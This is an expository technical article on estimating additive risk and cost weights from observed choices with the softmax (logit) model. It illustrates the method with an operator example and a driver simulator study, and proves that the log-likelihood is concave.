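# Inferring additive risk and cost weights from observed choices by maximum likelihood, and why the log-likelihood is concave

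## Choice among a finite set of actions: the softmax model

Discrete choice analysis is the study of decisions in which someone picks one option from a finite list, as when a commuter chooses between the car and the bus or a highway agency chooses among several routes for a road. Since the 1960s, economists and transport planners have used it to infer, from the decisions of people and organisations, how much importance they gave to time, money, danger and other differences between the options. When the options differ in risk and cost, the observer wants to know how much of one the chooser accepts to avoid the other. The chooser may be a person, an agency or an AI system.

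### The inverse problem

A decision-maker who knows how much each risk and each cost matters can weight and add them up for every action, then take the best one. An observer sees the risks, the costs and the action taken, and has to infer how much each risk and cost matters to the decision-maker.

In a situation s, the chooser takes exactly one action from a finite set A(s). A feature is a known number that measures one kind of risk or cost of an action, and the vector f(s,a) contains all the features of action a in situation s. Each feature has an unknown weight that is the same in every situation, and the vector w contains these weights. The total penalty of action a, where lower is better, is w·f(s,a), the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

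For example, an operator supervising a machine can brake, slow down or continue. The features (risk, cost) are (0,2) for braking, (1,1) for slowing down and (3,0) for continuing. If w₁ is the weight on risk and w₂ is the weight on cost, the penalties for these actions are 2w₂, w₁ + w₂ and 3w₁, respectively. The operator faces this situation ten times, braking three times, slowing down five times and continuing twice.

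If the operator always took the action with the lowest penalty, a single decision to slow down would place w₂ between w₁ and 2w₁, and further decisions to slow down would not narrow the range. The other five of the ten choices rule out this assumption unless both weights are zero, because an operator who strictly minimises a fixed penalty can take all three actions in the same situation only if their penalties are equal. So the observer needs a rule under which the operator usually takes low-penalty actions but sometimes takes others.

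### The softmax rule

The softmax choice model, or logit model, is such a rule. It gives action a in situation s the probability

p(a | s, w) = exp(−w·f(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(−w·f(s,b)),

where b runs over every action in A(s), including a itself. The exponential turns each penalty into a positive number, smaller for larger penalties, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. For any two actions the denominators cancel, so the odds of a against b are exp(w·f(s,b) − w·f(s,a)). Only the difference in penalty counts. An action whose penalty is one unit lower than another's is e times as likely, about 2.7 times; a gap of three units makes it about 20 times as likely. Adding the same amount to every penalty in a situation changes nothing.

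With weights of 2 on risk and 3 on cost, the operator's penalties are 6 for braking, 5 for slowing down and 6 for continuing. The softmax probabilities are 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, respectively.

Economists usually write the rule with a plus sign, because they work with utilities, which the chooser wants to be high. In *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's prize in economics, the exponent is σv, where v is the utility of an option and σ is a positive number. Setting v = −w·f(s,a) and σ = 1 makes the two formulas identical. A positive weight on risk therefore corresponds to a negative coefficient on risk in an economist's table.

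Researchers who train language models also use this formula. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt as the situation and the possible responses as the actions. They learn a reward (a penalty with its sign reversed) from the responses that people gave or preferred. In one version of their model, the reward is linear in a vector of features, as w·f(s,a) is.

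The temperature T measures how noisy the choices are, and the model divides every penalty by T before taking the exponential. (The Academy's σ is 1/T. Choices alone cannot separate T from the size of the weights, so the convention is to set T = 1.) As T grows without limit, the differences between the divided penalties shrink to zero and every action becomes equally likely. As T falls towards zero, all the probability goes to the action with the lowest penalty, or splits evenly between those that tie for lowest. The operator with weights 2 and 3 slows down with probability 0.356, just over a third, when T = 10, and with probability 0.9999 when T = 0.1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the noise-free limit is the textbook consumer of economics, who maximises utility without error.

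The noise in the choices is useful for the inverse problem. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who must pick one of several QR codes and receives a euro for each black square in it. With no time at all, the choice depends on prior information and on which code catches the eye, and it reveals nothing about a taste for money. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and picks the code with the most, 248 in the paper's picture. That choice reveals only a ranking, since the runner-up could have had 247 black squares or 50. The frequencies of the choices carry information about how far apart the options are only when the person has just enough time to sample a few squares from each code. The weights in w describe these distances, and an observer who saw only perfect choices would learn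 only inequalities.

### Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise

Many other formulas give low penalties high probabilities. Two arguments single out this one.

The psychologist Duncan Luce published the older one in 1959. He made an assumption about how choices from a long list relate to choices from a shorter one. Write p(a,A) for the probability of choosing a from the action set A, and p(B,A) for the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in a smaller set B. Luce's choice axiom is that

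p(a,A) = p(a,B) · p(B,A)

whenever B is part of A and a is in B. Choosing from the long list is then like settling on a shortlist and choosing again within it. The operator with weights 2 and 3 either brakes or slows down with probability 0.788. If continuing were impossible, the same operator would brake with probability 0.269. The product is 0.212, the probability of braking when all three actions are available.

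Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state Luce's theorem as follows: if every action has some chance of being chosen over every other, the axiom holds exactly when there is a function v such that p(a,A) equals exp(v(a)) divided by the sum of exp(v(b)) over all b in A. The function v is unique except for an additive constant.

The proof starts from the axiom, which means that the odds of a against b do not depend on what else is on the list. For any reference action r, let v(a) be the logarithm of the odds of a against r. In a list that contains a, b and r, the odds of a against b are the odds of a against r divided by the odds of b against r, which is exp(v(a) − v(b)). By the axiom, these odds are the same in every list that contains a and b. The only probabilities that have these ratios and add up to one are the softmax probabilities.

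The theorem does not restrict the form of v. Luce's axiom therefore does not justify the further assumption that v(a) is the negative of a weighted sum of features.

The axiom fails in some simple cases. McFadden (1976), in the survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*, illustrates an objection that the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. Some people choose between a pony and a bicycle, and half take the pony. If a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour, one would expect half of them still to take the pony and a quarter to take each bicycle. Luce's axiom requires the odds between the pony and the first bicycle to stay even, so each option gets a third. An observer who lists two nearly identical ways of braking as separate actions risks the same error.

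The other argument starts from a chooser who does minimise penalties, but whose penalties include something the observer cannot see. Suppose the chooser takes the action with the largest v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) = −w·f(s,a) and the ε(a) are independent random terms that all follow the Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution. The probability that ε is below x is then exp(−exp(−x)), and the density at x is exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007).

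The softmax rule then follows by integration. If the noise of action a equals x, a is chosen when ε(b) is below x + v(a) − v(b) for every other action b. The probability of this is the product of the terms exp(−exp(−x − v(a) + v(b))), one for each b. Multiplying the product by the density of ε(a) at x gives exp(−x) · exp(−S·exp(−x)), where S is the sum of exp(v(b) − v(a)) over the whole action set, including a. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the integral over all x into the integral of exp(−S·t) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S, or exp(v(a)) divided by the sum of exp(v(b)) over all actions b.

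McFadden adds the converse that if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution, which he calls Weibull, leads to Luce's formula. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had tried the normal distribution in 1927. It works well for two actions, but for more the probabilities have no convenient formula. In 1976 McFadden considered computing them numerically to be burdensome for four or five actions and impractical beyond that. He found the softmax version appealing because it was easy to compute and agreed with a theory of utility-maximising consumers. Those are reasons to use the Gumbel distribution, but they are not evidence that the unseen part of anyone's penalties follows it.

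Psychologists and economists also interpret the randomness differently. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the psychologists treated individual choice as random in itself, while McFadden treated it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's missing information. Both interpretations lead to the same formula. One person who draws fresh noise for every decision produces the same statistics as a crowd of people with fixed but different tastes who each decide once. A good fit therefore does not show whether the operator chooses randomly or responds each time to something the observer did not record.

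### How McFadden turned the formula into a method

McFadden built on Luce's theory of choice probabilities to estimate weights from records of real decisions. In *Daniel L. McFadden*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he dates this work to 1964, when he was a young economist at Berkeley. A graduate student, Phoebe Cottingham, had data on the freeway routes that California's highway authorities had chosen, and wanted a way to study how an institution makes decisions. McFadden worked out a statistical model for her from Luce's axioms and linked it to the economic theory of choice through random utility. In 1965 he wrote a computer program to fit the model by maximum likelihood. He credits Henri Theil and John Cragg with parallel work, which he learned of on a visit to Chicago in 1966–67.

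The freeway study appeared much later. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) tried to infer from the California Division of Highways' route choices a criterion that the agency behaved as if it were following. He tested what form of cost-benefit calculation the agency used, how it valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether politics influenced its choices. This is the full inverse problem, with routes as the actions. Weights fitted in this way describe a pattern in the decisions, even if the agency's engineers never wrote such weights down.

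By then McFadden had put the model to a harder test by forecasting the share of commuters who would use the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) while it was still under construction around San Francisco. He recalled in Access Magazine that the official 1973 forecast gave BART about 15 percent of work trips. His group fitted its models to a survey of individual travellers and forecast 6.3 percent. In 1975 the actual share was 6.2 percent.

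McFadden said the forecast was right partly for the wrong reasons. His group had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, so the total was almost exactly right even though parts of the account of how travellers choose were wrong. This matters to anyone who wants the weights themselves and not only a forecast, because an accurate total doesn't show that the weights are right.

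### Likelihood and log-likelihood

To fit weights to choices, the observer needs a measure of how well a given w accounts for the data. Suppose there are n choices, with action a_i taken in situation s_i. The likelihood of w is the probability that the softmax model with weights w gives to exactly these choices. If the choices are independent given the situations, it is the product of the n probabilities p(a_i | s_i, w). The likelihood is a function of w, with the data held fixed. It is the probability of the data if w were the true weight vector, not the probability that w is the true weight vector.

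Products of many small numbers are awkward, so statisticians take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best w where it was. With ln for the natural logarithm, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = Σ_i [ −w·f(s_i,a_i) − ln Σ_b exp(−w·f(s_i,b)) ],

where i runs over the observed choices and b over the actions in A(s_i). Each choice contributes two terms: minus the penalty of the action taken, and minus a term that pools the penalties of everything on offer. Bierlaire writes the function in the same form with utilities, and notes that it is concave when utility is linear in the parameters. Maximum likelihood estimation consists of finding the w at which ℓ(w) is highest.

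The inner sum includes the actions that the operator rejected, so the observer must know the risk and cost of every available action, not just the chosen one. Zeng and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation of the model.

McFadden warns that the formula also assumes a sample drawn without regard to which option people chose. A survey of bus passengers breaks this assumption because everyone in it chose the bus. A file containing only the occasions when an operator braked breaks it too. Maximising ℓ(w) on such data generally gives wrong weights, however large the sample, unless the analyst reweights the observations.

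For the operator's ten choices the sum is short. The features of the chosen actions add up to 11 units of risk and 11 units of cost, so

ℓ(w) = −11w₁ − 11w₂ − 10 ln( exp(−2w₂) + exp(−w₁ − w₂) + exp(−3w₁) ).

At zero weights every action has probability 1/3, and ℓ = 10 ln(1/3) = −10.99. An observer who knew nothing about the operator would get this value, so it is a baseline for comparing other weights.

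| Weights (risk, cost) | Brake | Slow down | Continue | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −10.99 |
| (1, 0) | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 | −14.49 |
| (2, 3) | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | −10.51 |
| (20, 30) | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | −50.00 |

An operator who cared only about risk, with weights (1, 0), would brake most of the time, but this one braked only 3 times in 10. Those weights make the ten choices less probable than zero weights do, under which all three actions are equally likely. The weights (2, 3) make the choices about 1.6 times as probable as zero weights do. Multiplying (2, 3) by ten keeps slowing down as the best action but gives the other two actions probabilities near zero. The operator took those two actions five times, and each of those choices lowers the log-likelihood by about 10. None of the four pairs maximizes the likelihood.

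## Additive risk and cost, and a study of drivers that fitted their weights

The penalty w·f(s,a) is additive, meaning linear in the weights. At the midpoint between two weight vectors, each action's penalty is the average of its penalties at those two vectors. This condition concerns how w enters the formula, so the features can depend on the situation and the action in any way, as long as the observer can compute each one as a number before fitting anything.

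### Curved features and unknowns inside them

In the operator's example, continuing has a risk of 3. An observer who believes that danger grows faster than this score can square it, so that the risks of braking, slowing down and continuing become 0, 1 and 9. The penalty for continuing is then 9w₁ instead of 3w₁, which is still linear in w₁. If the observer does not know the right power and fits it as k along with the weights, the penalty becomes 3^k · w₁. With w₁ = 1, raising k from 1 to 2 adds 6 to the penalty, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 18. The penalty is not linear in k, so the model is no longer additive.

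Transport researchers face the same choice with travel time. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, points out that if utility is linear in time, five extra minutes matter as much on a two-hour trip as on a five-minute one. Taking the logarithm of the time makes an extra minute count for less on a long trip. The model stays linear in its parameters because the analyst transforms the data before fitting, though the weight's unit and meaning change. *BIOGEME* (Bierlaire, 2003), the paper on his estimation software, also describes the Box-Tukey transform, which replaces x with ((x + α)^λ − 1)/λ. The result is an ordinary feature if the analyst fixes α and λ in advance, but estimating them puts unknown parameters inside the feature. Bierlaire warns that the maximisation problems his software handles are usually not concave.

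The danger from an obstacle on a road is often modelled as a bell curve, exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance to the obstacle and σ sets the width. The curve has height 1 at the obstacle and falls towards zero further away. If σ is fixed, the curve can be a feature in an additive model, and doubling its weight doubles its contribution everywhere. The height is not linear in σ, however. One metre from the obstacle, it is 0.00001 when σ is 0.3 metres, 0.06 when σ is 0.6 metres and 0.29 when σ is 0.9 metres. An observer who is unsure of the width can keep the model additive by including several curves of fixed widths, each with its own weight, but then has more weights to estimate.

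Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, fitted unknown parameters inside the risk field itself. The field is a bell curve across the car's expected path, and it widens with the distance ahead and with the steering angle. The unknown parameters are the rates of widening and the look-ahead time at which the field fades to nothing. They searched a grid of values for the combination that best matched the steering, speed and lane position of one 25-year-old volunteer in a simulator.

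Another option is to set the unknowns inside the features using other evidence. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, fitted the softmax formula to data from pairs of people driving small one-person vehicles next to each other. Most of their features are distances from a preferred value, such as the gap of about 1.4 metres that the drivers kept between the vehicles. They set the preferred values separately and fitted only the weights by maximum likelihood.

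Additivity does restrict behaviour in one respect, because an extra unit of one feature adds the same amount to the penalty whatever the other features are. An observer who thinks speed makes a nearby obstacle more dangerous has to include a feature for that, such as speed multiplied by the height of the bell curve.

### The risk-field model

In *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022) applied the additive softmax model to people steering around obstacles. They prove that the log-likelihood is concave, requiring only that the features be well defined and non-negative. The next section covers this result.

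The situation is the state of the car at one instant: its position, speed and heading. An action is a pair of controls, an acceleration u₁ and a turning rate u₂. The model assumes that the driver works out where the car would be if these controls stayed the same for a fixed preview time. The penalty is the risk of that future state plus the cost of the controls themselves:

risk = A·(distance to centre line)² + B·exp(−(distance to next obstacle)² / 0.3²) + C·(speed − 20)²

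cost = D·u₁² + E·u₂²

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The 0.3 is the diameter of an obstacle, and 20 m/s is roughly the 45 mph that the drivers had to maintain. The nonnegative weights A to E form the vector w, and the five expressions they multiply are the features. The features are nonlinear, but they contain no unknowns once the preview time is fixed, so the penalty is additive.

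Jensen and colleagues make the action set finite by letting the acceleration run from −1 to 1 m/s² in steps of 0.1 and the turning rate from −0.5 to 0.5 radians per second in steps of 0.05. They count 400 choices, but each grid has 21 values, which makes 441. The miscount does not harm the method, but the range of accelerations matters because it excludes hard braking. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² takes 20 seconds to stop.

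A worked case gives an idea of the sizes. A car drives along the centre line of a straight road at 20 m/s, and an obstacle lies on the line 24 metres ahead. The preview time is 1.2 seconds, so a driver who changes nothing will be exactly at the obstacle when it ends. With the median weights from the study (A = 0.544, B = 16.349, C = 0, D = 1.416, E = 40.782), four of the 441 actions have these penalties:

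| Action | Lane | Obstacle | Controls | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 0 | 16.349 | 0 | 16.349 |
| Turn at 0.05 rad/s | 0.282 | 0.052 | 0.102 | 0.435 |
| Turn at 0.1 rad/s | 1.125 | 0.000 | 0.408 | 1.533 |
| Brake at 0.9 m/s², no turn | 0 | 0.154 | 1.147 | 1.301 |

The gentle turn is about eight million times as likely as going straight on, and three times as likely as the sharper turn. That is sensible, but the obstacle feature has two weaknesses. First, the gentle turn moves the car only 0.72 metres sideways, so if the recorded position is the middle of the car, a car 1.8 metres wide would still hit the obstacle. Second, a larger B hardly helps, because the width of the curve is fixed. The obstacle term falls to one unit of penalty at 0.50 metres from the obstacle when B is 16.3, and at 0.65 metres when B is 110.9.

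The other weakness comes from evaluating only the end of the preview. Braking slightly while heading straight for the obstacle gets a lower penalty than the sharper turn, because the car would still be 0.65 metres short of the obstacle after 1.2 seconds. No choice of weights can correct either weakness, so the analyst would have to change the features.

### Six drivers in a simulator

Jensen and colleagues collected their data from six engineering students at Purdue University, three women and three men, with a mean age of 21. The students drove a simulated car at night along a 4.8-kilometre course without other traffic, and had to steer with only their non-dominant hand. They were told to stay in the lane, avoid the tyres in it and keep to 45 mph. There were four tyres along the course, each visible only after a curve. Five students drove the course three times and one drove it four times,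 for a total of 19 trials and 76 encounters with a tyre. The simulator recorded the state of the car and the controls 60 times a second.

The researchers fitted a separate set of five weights to every encounter. They did this for preview times of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, so there were 76 fits for each, and then kept the preview time with the highest likelihood for each encounter. The weights from the best fits were spread as follows:

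| Weight | What it penalises | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Distance from the centre line | 0.248 | 0.544 | 0.939 |
| B | Closeness to the obstacle | 0.000 | 16.349 | 110.864 |
| C | Departure from the target speed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| D | Acceleration and braking | 0.000 | 1.416 | 11.827 |
| E | Turning rate | 14.233 | 40.782 | 99.543 |

The features have different units, so E being 75 times as large as A does not by itself make it more important. At the median weights, the penalty is 0.54 for a car one metre from the centre line and 0.41 for a turning rate of 0.1 radians per second.

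The spread of B, from 0 to 110.9, could reflect real differences in caution, but it could also come from the shape of the feature. The bell curve is as narrow along the road as across it, so the obstacle term distinguishes between controls only while the previewed position is within about a metre of the tyre. At 20 m/s the car covers that stretch in a tenth of a second, or about six samples. The other samples contain almost no information about B, and if the driver began to turn a moment earlier, even those six may contain very little.

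C was zero or close to it in at least half of the fits, which means practically no penalty for missing the target speed. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the drivers gave the speed instruction a low priority, and they did observe that the drivers failed to follow it. A fitted weight can also be zero because the best-fitting value was negative and the constraint ruled it out.

The researchers also conclude that the weights characterise individual drivers. But their table pools all six drivers, and they do not check whether two encounters by the same driver give more similar weights than encounters by different drivers, so most of the variation in the weights could be within drivers. Other studies make stronger assumptions to get more data per weight. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the weights as constant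 over time, on the grounds that preferences change little on a simple highway. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) uses as a comparison a linear driver model with one set of weights for all drivers, learned from 819 vehicles.

### The preview time and the 60 samples a second

In 72 of the 76 encounters (94.7%), the best preview time was 1.2 seconds, the largest value that the researchers tried. The likelihood may still be rising at that point, so the true optimum may be longer. The drivers had time to look further ahead, as *Using Artificial Potential Fields to Model Driver Situational Awareness*, a follow-up paper on the same experiment by Jensen, Luster and colleagues, puts the warning before each obstacle at about two seconds. Kolekar and colleagues arrived at a look-ahead time of 3.5 seconds for their volunteer, but that time marks the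 far end of a whole field and is not directly comparable with a single previewed instant.

A longer preview would also change the fitted weights A, B and E, because every risk feature would take different values. At 20 m/s, a turning rate of 0.05 radians per second moves the car 0.72 metres sideways in 1.2 seconds and 2.0 metres in two seconds. The preview time is an unknown inside the features, so a model that fitted it jointly with the weights would not be additive, and the researchers therefore tried a few fixed values.

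The sampling rate causes a different problem. The likelihood treats every sample as a separate decision, but drivers don't make 60 steering decisions a second, so neighbouring samples are nearly identical. Exact copies would only multiply the log-likelihood by a constant, which would leave the best weights unchanged but make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Other kinds of dependence can also shift the weights. For example, the model's description of the car omits the steering wheel's current position, but drivers move the wheel smoothly, so each turning rate depends on the one before.

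Morales and Ferreri sampled much more sparsely. From 245,608 paired samples covering 409 minutes of driving, they drew 900 for the fit, an average of at most one every 27 seconds. They took a quarter of the 900 from moments when the vehicle was moving at less than 0.6 m/s, because a fit without low speeds would not have penalized standing still. To test whether the preferences held for new drivers, they refitted the model ten times, leaving out a different pair of drivers each time.

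### How well the weights predicted the driving

Jensen and colleagues tested their model on the 17 trials in which the driver hit nothing. For each trial they fitted the weights to the first two obstacles, with a preview time of 1.2 seconds, and used those weights to simulate 100 drives past the last two. They then measured the distance between the median simulated position at each moment and the driver's actual path.

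| Seconds ahead | Median error (m) | Largest error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.37 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.48 |

Jensen and colleagues call this promising because the error 20 seconds ahead is below 3 metres, the width of the lane. This standard is lenient, because a rule that placed the car on the centre line would never be more than 1.5 metres from a driver inside the lane. They report no comparison with such a rule. The error falls between 10 and 20 seconds, but this does not show that the model improves with time. They suggest that the shape of the course, such as a bend at that point, may explain the fall, and that the model can also correct itself by returning to the lane.

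The measure also ignores timing. A simulated car far behind the real one has no error if it is anywhere on the real one's path. This matters because the model predicted speed poorly. The mean error was 0.1 m/s one second ahead, 1.3 m/s at 10 seconds and 2.5 m/s at 20 seconds, and in some cases the error reached 4 m/s. If an error grew steadily to 2.5 m/s over 20 seconds, always in the same direction, the simulated car would end up 25 metres from the real one along the road. The model tended to predict speeds that were too low in sharp turns. The researchers think that drivers moved towards the edge of the lane there, which let them steer less and accelerate. They suggest that a driver's confidence, which the model has no feature for, may also affect speed.

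In further simulations, they moved one weight at a time to its 5th or 95th percentile and kept the others at their medians. A high value of A kept the car close to the centre line, a high B made it pass farther from the obstacle, and a high D made its acceleration more even. These runs confirm that each weight affects the model's driving as its feature suggests. They are not evidence that a cautious driver has a high B, because no real drivers took part.

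### What the researchers did with the model next

In the follow-up paper, published in December 2022, Jensen and colleagues use the model to infer whether a driver has noticed an obstacle. They give an unaware driver the same penalty as an aware one, except that B is zero. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule at every sample, comparing how probable the driver's controls are with and without the obstacle term. In one encounter that ended in a collision, the probability that the driver was unaware rose from 0.5 to nearly 1 about a second before impact. In another, where the driver steered clear, it fell below 0.1 nearly a second before the car passed the tyre.

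These are selected cases, and the researchers had no independent record of what the drivers had noticed. They acknowledge that a driver who sees the obstacle early but reacts late would look unaware. The method also cannot distinguish a driver who has not seen the tyre from one who does not mind hitting it, because B is zero for both. The researchers used the mean fitted weights for every driver. For B, the mean is 30.0 and the standard deviation is 50.7, so a single value describes few of the encounters well.

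In *Research Statement*, Jensen writes that the framework produces realistic driving and can predict collisions. The claim about collisions is based on those selected encounters. The *Publications* page on Jensen's website, which goes up to spring 2024, lists no other paper that uses risk fields. In later work on human operators, such as people learning to fly drones, Jensen scores the operators against formal descriptions of the task and does not infer weights from their choices.

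## Why the log-likelihood is concave

The four weight vectors in the operator's table have log-likelihoods between −50.00 and −10.51. These values alone don't show whether a much better vector exists elsewhere, or whether the log-likelihood has several separate peaks of different heights. For the additive softmax model, the log-likelihood is concave, so it can't have separate peaks.

A function is concave if its graph never lies below the straight line between two of its points. For the log-likelihood this means that

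ℓ(t·u + (1−t)·w) ≥ t·ℓ(u) + (1−t)·ℓ(w)

for any two weight vectors u and w and any t between 0 and 1. A convex function satisfies the reverse inequality, so minus a convex function is concave. Linear functions are both.

In the operator's example, the log-likelihood is −10.99 at zero weights and −10.51 at (2, 3), an average of −10.75. At the midpoint, (1, 1.5), it is −10.44, which is higher than the average, as concavity requires. For zero weights and (20, 30), the average is −30.49, and the log-likelihood at the midpoint, (10, 15), is again higher, at −25.13.

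### The theorem and its proof

The log-likelihood ℓ(w) is concave in w, whatever choices the observer recorded, if every action set is finite, the features are known numbers, and the penalty of each action is w·f(s,a).

Bierlaire cites a 1974 paper by McFadden for this result, and *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025) uses it as the starting point for newer ways of fitting the model. The proof by Jensen and colleagues does not use their assumption that the features are non-negative, and it works for weights of either sign.

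Take a single choice, of action a in situation s. The logarithm of its probability is

ln p(a | s, w) = −w·f(s,a) − ln Σ_b exp(−w·f(s,b)).

The term −w·f(s,a) is linear in w, because f(s,a) is a fixed list of numbers. What remains is minus a log-sum-exp. This function takes N numbers and returns

lse(z) = ln( exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N) ),

and here z_b = −w·f(s,b), the penalty of action b with its sign reversed. Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. For the operator with weights (2,3), the three numbers are −6, −5 and −6. Their maximum is −5 and their log-sum-exp is −4.45. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, warn that some authors call this function "softmax" too, although it returns one number and not a list of probabilities.

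Suppose for now that lse(z) is convex in z. Each z_b is linear in w, so a straight line in weight space maps to a straight line in z, and log-sum-exp is also convex in w. This step requires the penalty to be additive. The log-probability of a choice contains log-sum-exp with a minus sign, which makes that term concave, and adding the linear term −w·f(s,a) does not change its curvature. So the log-probability of one choice is concave. The log-likelihood ℓ is the sum of these log-probabilities over all the choices, and adding their concavity inequalities shows that ℓ is concave too.

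This argument does not depend on the number of actions. *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis* (Tran and Mai, 2023) applies it to people who pick several items at once, such as a household choosing a mix of vehicles. Each permitted combination is treated as one action, which can make the action set enormous. The utility of a combination is the sum of the utilities of its items, so it is still linear in the weights and the log-likelihood is still concave. In their proof, Tran and Mai describe the log-sum-exp term as concave, which is true only if the term includes the minus sign in front of it.

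Taking the logarithm turns the likelihood from a product into a sum and also makes each term concave. With two actions, the probability of choosing one of them is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is how much lower its penalty is than the other's. This S-shaped curve bends upwards when d is negative and downwards when d is positive, so the likelihood itself is not concave. The logarithm of the probability, −ln(1 + exp(−d)), bends downwards for all values of d.

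All that is missing is the convexity of log-sum-exp. There are three common proofs, and each brings out something different about the function.

### Convexity as a variance

The derivative of lse(z) with respect to z_b is exp(z_b) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability p_b. If z_b rises, p_b rises at the rate p_b(1 − p_b), and the probability p_c of any other action falls at the rate p_b·p_c. These rates are the second derivatives of log-sum-exp. Together they form the matrix

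diag(p) − pp′,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp′ has the product p_b·p_c in row b and column c. A matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian. A smooth function is convex if multiplying its Hessian by the same vector v on both sides never gives a negative number, whatever v is. For log-sum-exp the result is

v′(diag(p) − pp′)v = Σ_b p_b·v_b² − (Σ_b p_b·v_b)².

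The right-hand side is the variance of a quantity that equals v_b with probability p_b, because it is the mean of the quantity's square minus the square of its mean. It therefore cannot be negative.

The variance is zero only when v_b is the same for every action. Moving z in such a direction adds the same constant to every z_b, which raises lse(z) by that constant and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Log-sum-exp is therefore convex but not strictly convex, because it is linear in this direction.

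This proof also gives the amount of curvature, which the report's later Hessian calculations depend on. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (2025) uses the same proof to show more generally that the log-likelihood is concave for every canonical exponential family, that is, every family with densities proportional to exp(θ·s(x)), where θ contains the unknown parameters and s(x) is a fixed vector of functions. The softmax choice model is the case θ = w and s = −f.

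### Convexity from Hölder's inequality

Hölder's inequality gives the result without any derivatives. In the form needed here, it states that for positive numbers g_b and h_b and any t between 0 and 1,

Σ_b g_b^t · h_b^(1−t) ≤ (Σ_b g_b)^t · (Σ_b h_b)^(1−t).

Hölder's inequality follows from u^t · v^(1−t) ≤ t·u + (1−t)·v, which holds for all positive u and v because the logarithm is concave. For each b, let u be g_b divided by the sum of all the g's, and v be h_b divided by the sum of all the h's. Adding the inequalities for all b gives t + (1−t) = 1 on the right. Multiplying both sides by (sum of the g's)^t · (sum of the h's)^(1−t) then gives Hölder's inequality.

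Now take two vectors y and z and set g_b = exp(y_b) and h_b = exp(z_b). The left-hand side becomes the sum of exp(t·y_b + (1−t)·z_b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

lse(t·y + (1−t)·z) ≤ t·lse(y) + (1−t)·lse(z),

which is the definition of convexity.

*On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning* (2022) presents this as the standard proof for exponential families with a vector of parameters. The proof needs few assumptions. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) uses it for a close relative of log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the average of exp(λX) for a random number X, and points out that it doesn't require checking first that the function is twice differentiable. That check is trivial for a finite action set, but it takes more work when a chooser can pick any steering angle in a range and an integral replaces the sum.

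*A Variance Representation Formula for Hölder's Inequality* (Hung, 2026) derives an exact formula for the gap between the two sides of Hölder's inequality, using the variances from the previous proof. Hung works with integrals, but the same calculation holds for sums. The gap is a weighted integral, along the straight line from z to y, of the variance of y_b − z_b under the softmax probabilities at each point. The weights are largest at the point where the inequality is applied and fall to zero at both ends. For the midpoint, they integrate to 1/8.

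This holds in the operator example. As the weights move from zero to (2,3), the three penalties rise by 6, 5 and 6. The variance of these increases is p(1−p), where p is the probability of slowing down. It starts at 0.222, peaks at 0.250 when p is one half, and ends at 0.244. For ten choices, the log-likelihood at the midpoint must therefore exceed the average of its values at the two ends by between 10 × 0.222/8 = 0.278 and 10 × 0.250/8 = 0.313. The actual difference is 0.307.

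### Convexity from entropy

The entropy of a probability distribution q over the actions is H(q) = −Σ_b q_b·ln q_b. It measures how spread out the distribution is, from zero when one action is certain to ln N when all N actions are equally likely. Log-sum-exp is the solution of a maximisation problem:

lse(z) = max over q of [ q·z + H(q) ].

To see why, let p be the softmax probabilities for z. Then z_b = ln p_b + lse(z), and substituting this into the bracket gives

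q·z + H(q) = lse(z) − Σ_b q_b·ln(q_b/p_b).

The sum on the right is the relative entropy of q with respect to p. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the bracket never exceeds lse(z), and it equals lse(z) when q is the softmax distribution.

For any fixed q, the bracket is a linear function of z plus a constant. Log-sum-exp is the maximum of these functions over q, and a maximum of such functions is convex. With q fixed at the choice that maximizes the bracket at the midpoint between y and z, the bracket's value there is the average of its values at y and z. Each of those values is at most the log-sum-exp at the same point, so the log-sum-exp at the midpoint is at most the average of the log-sum-exp at y and z.

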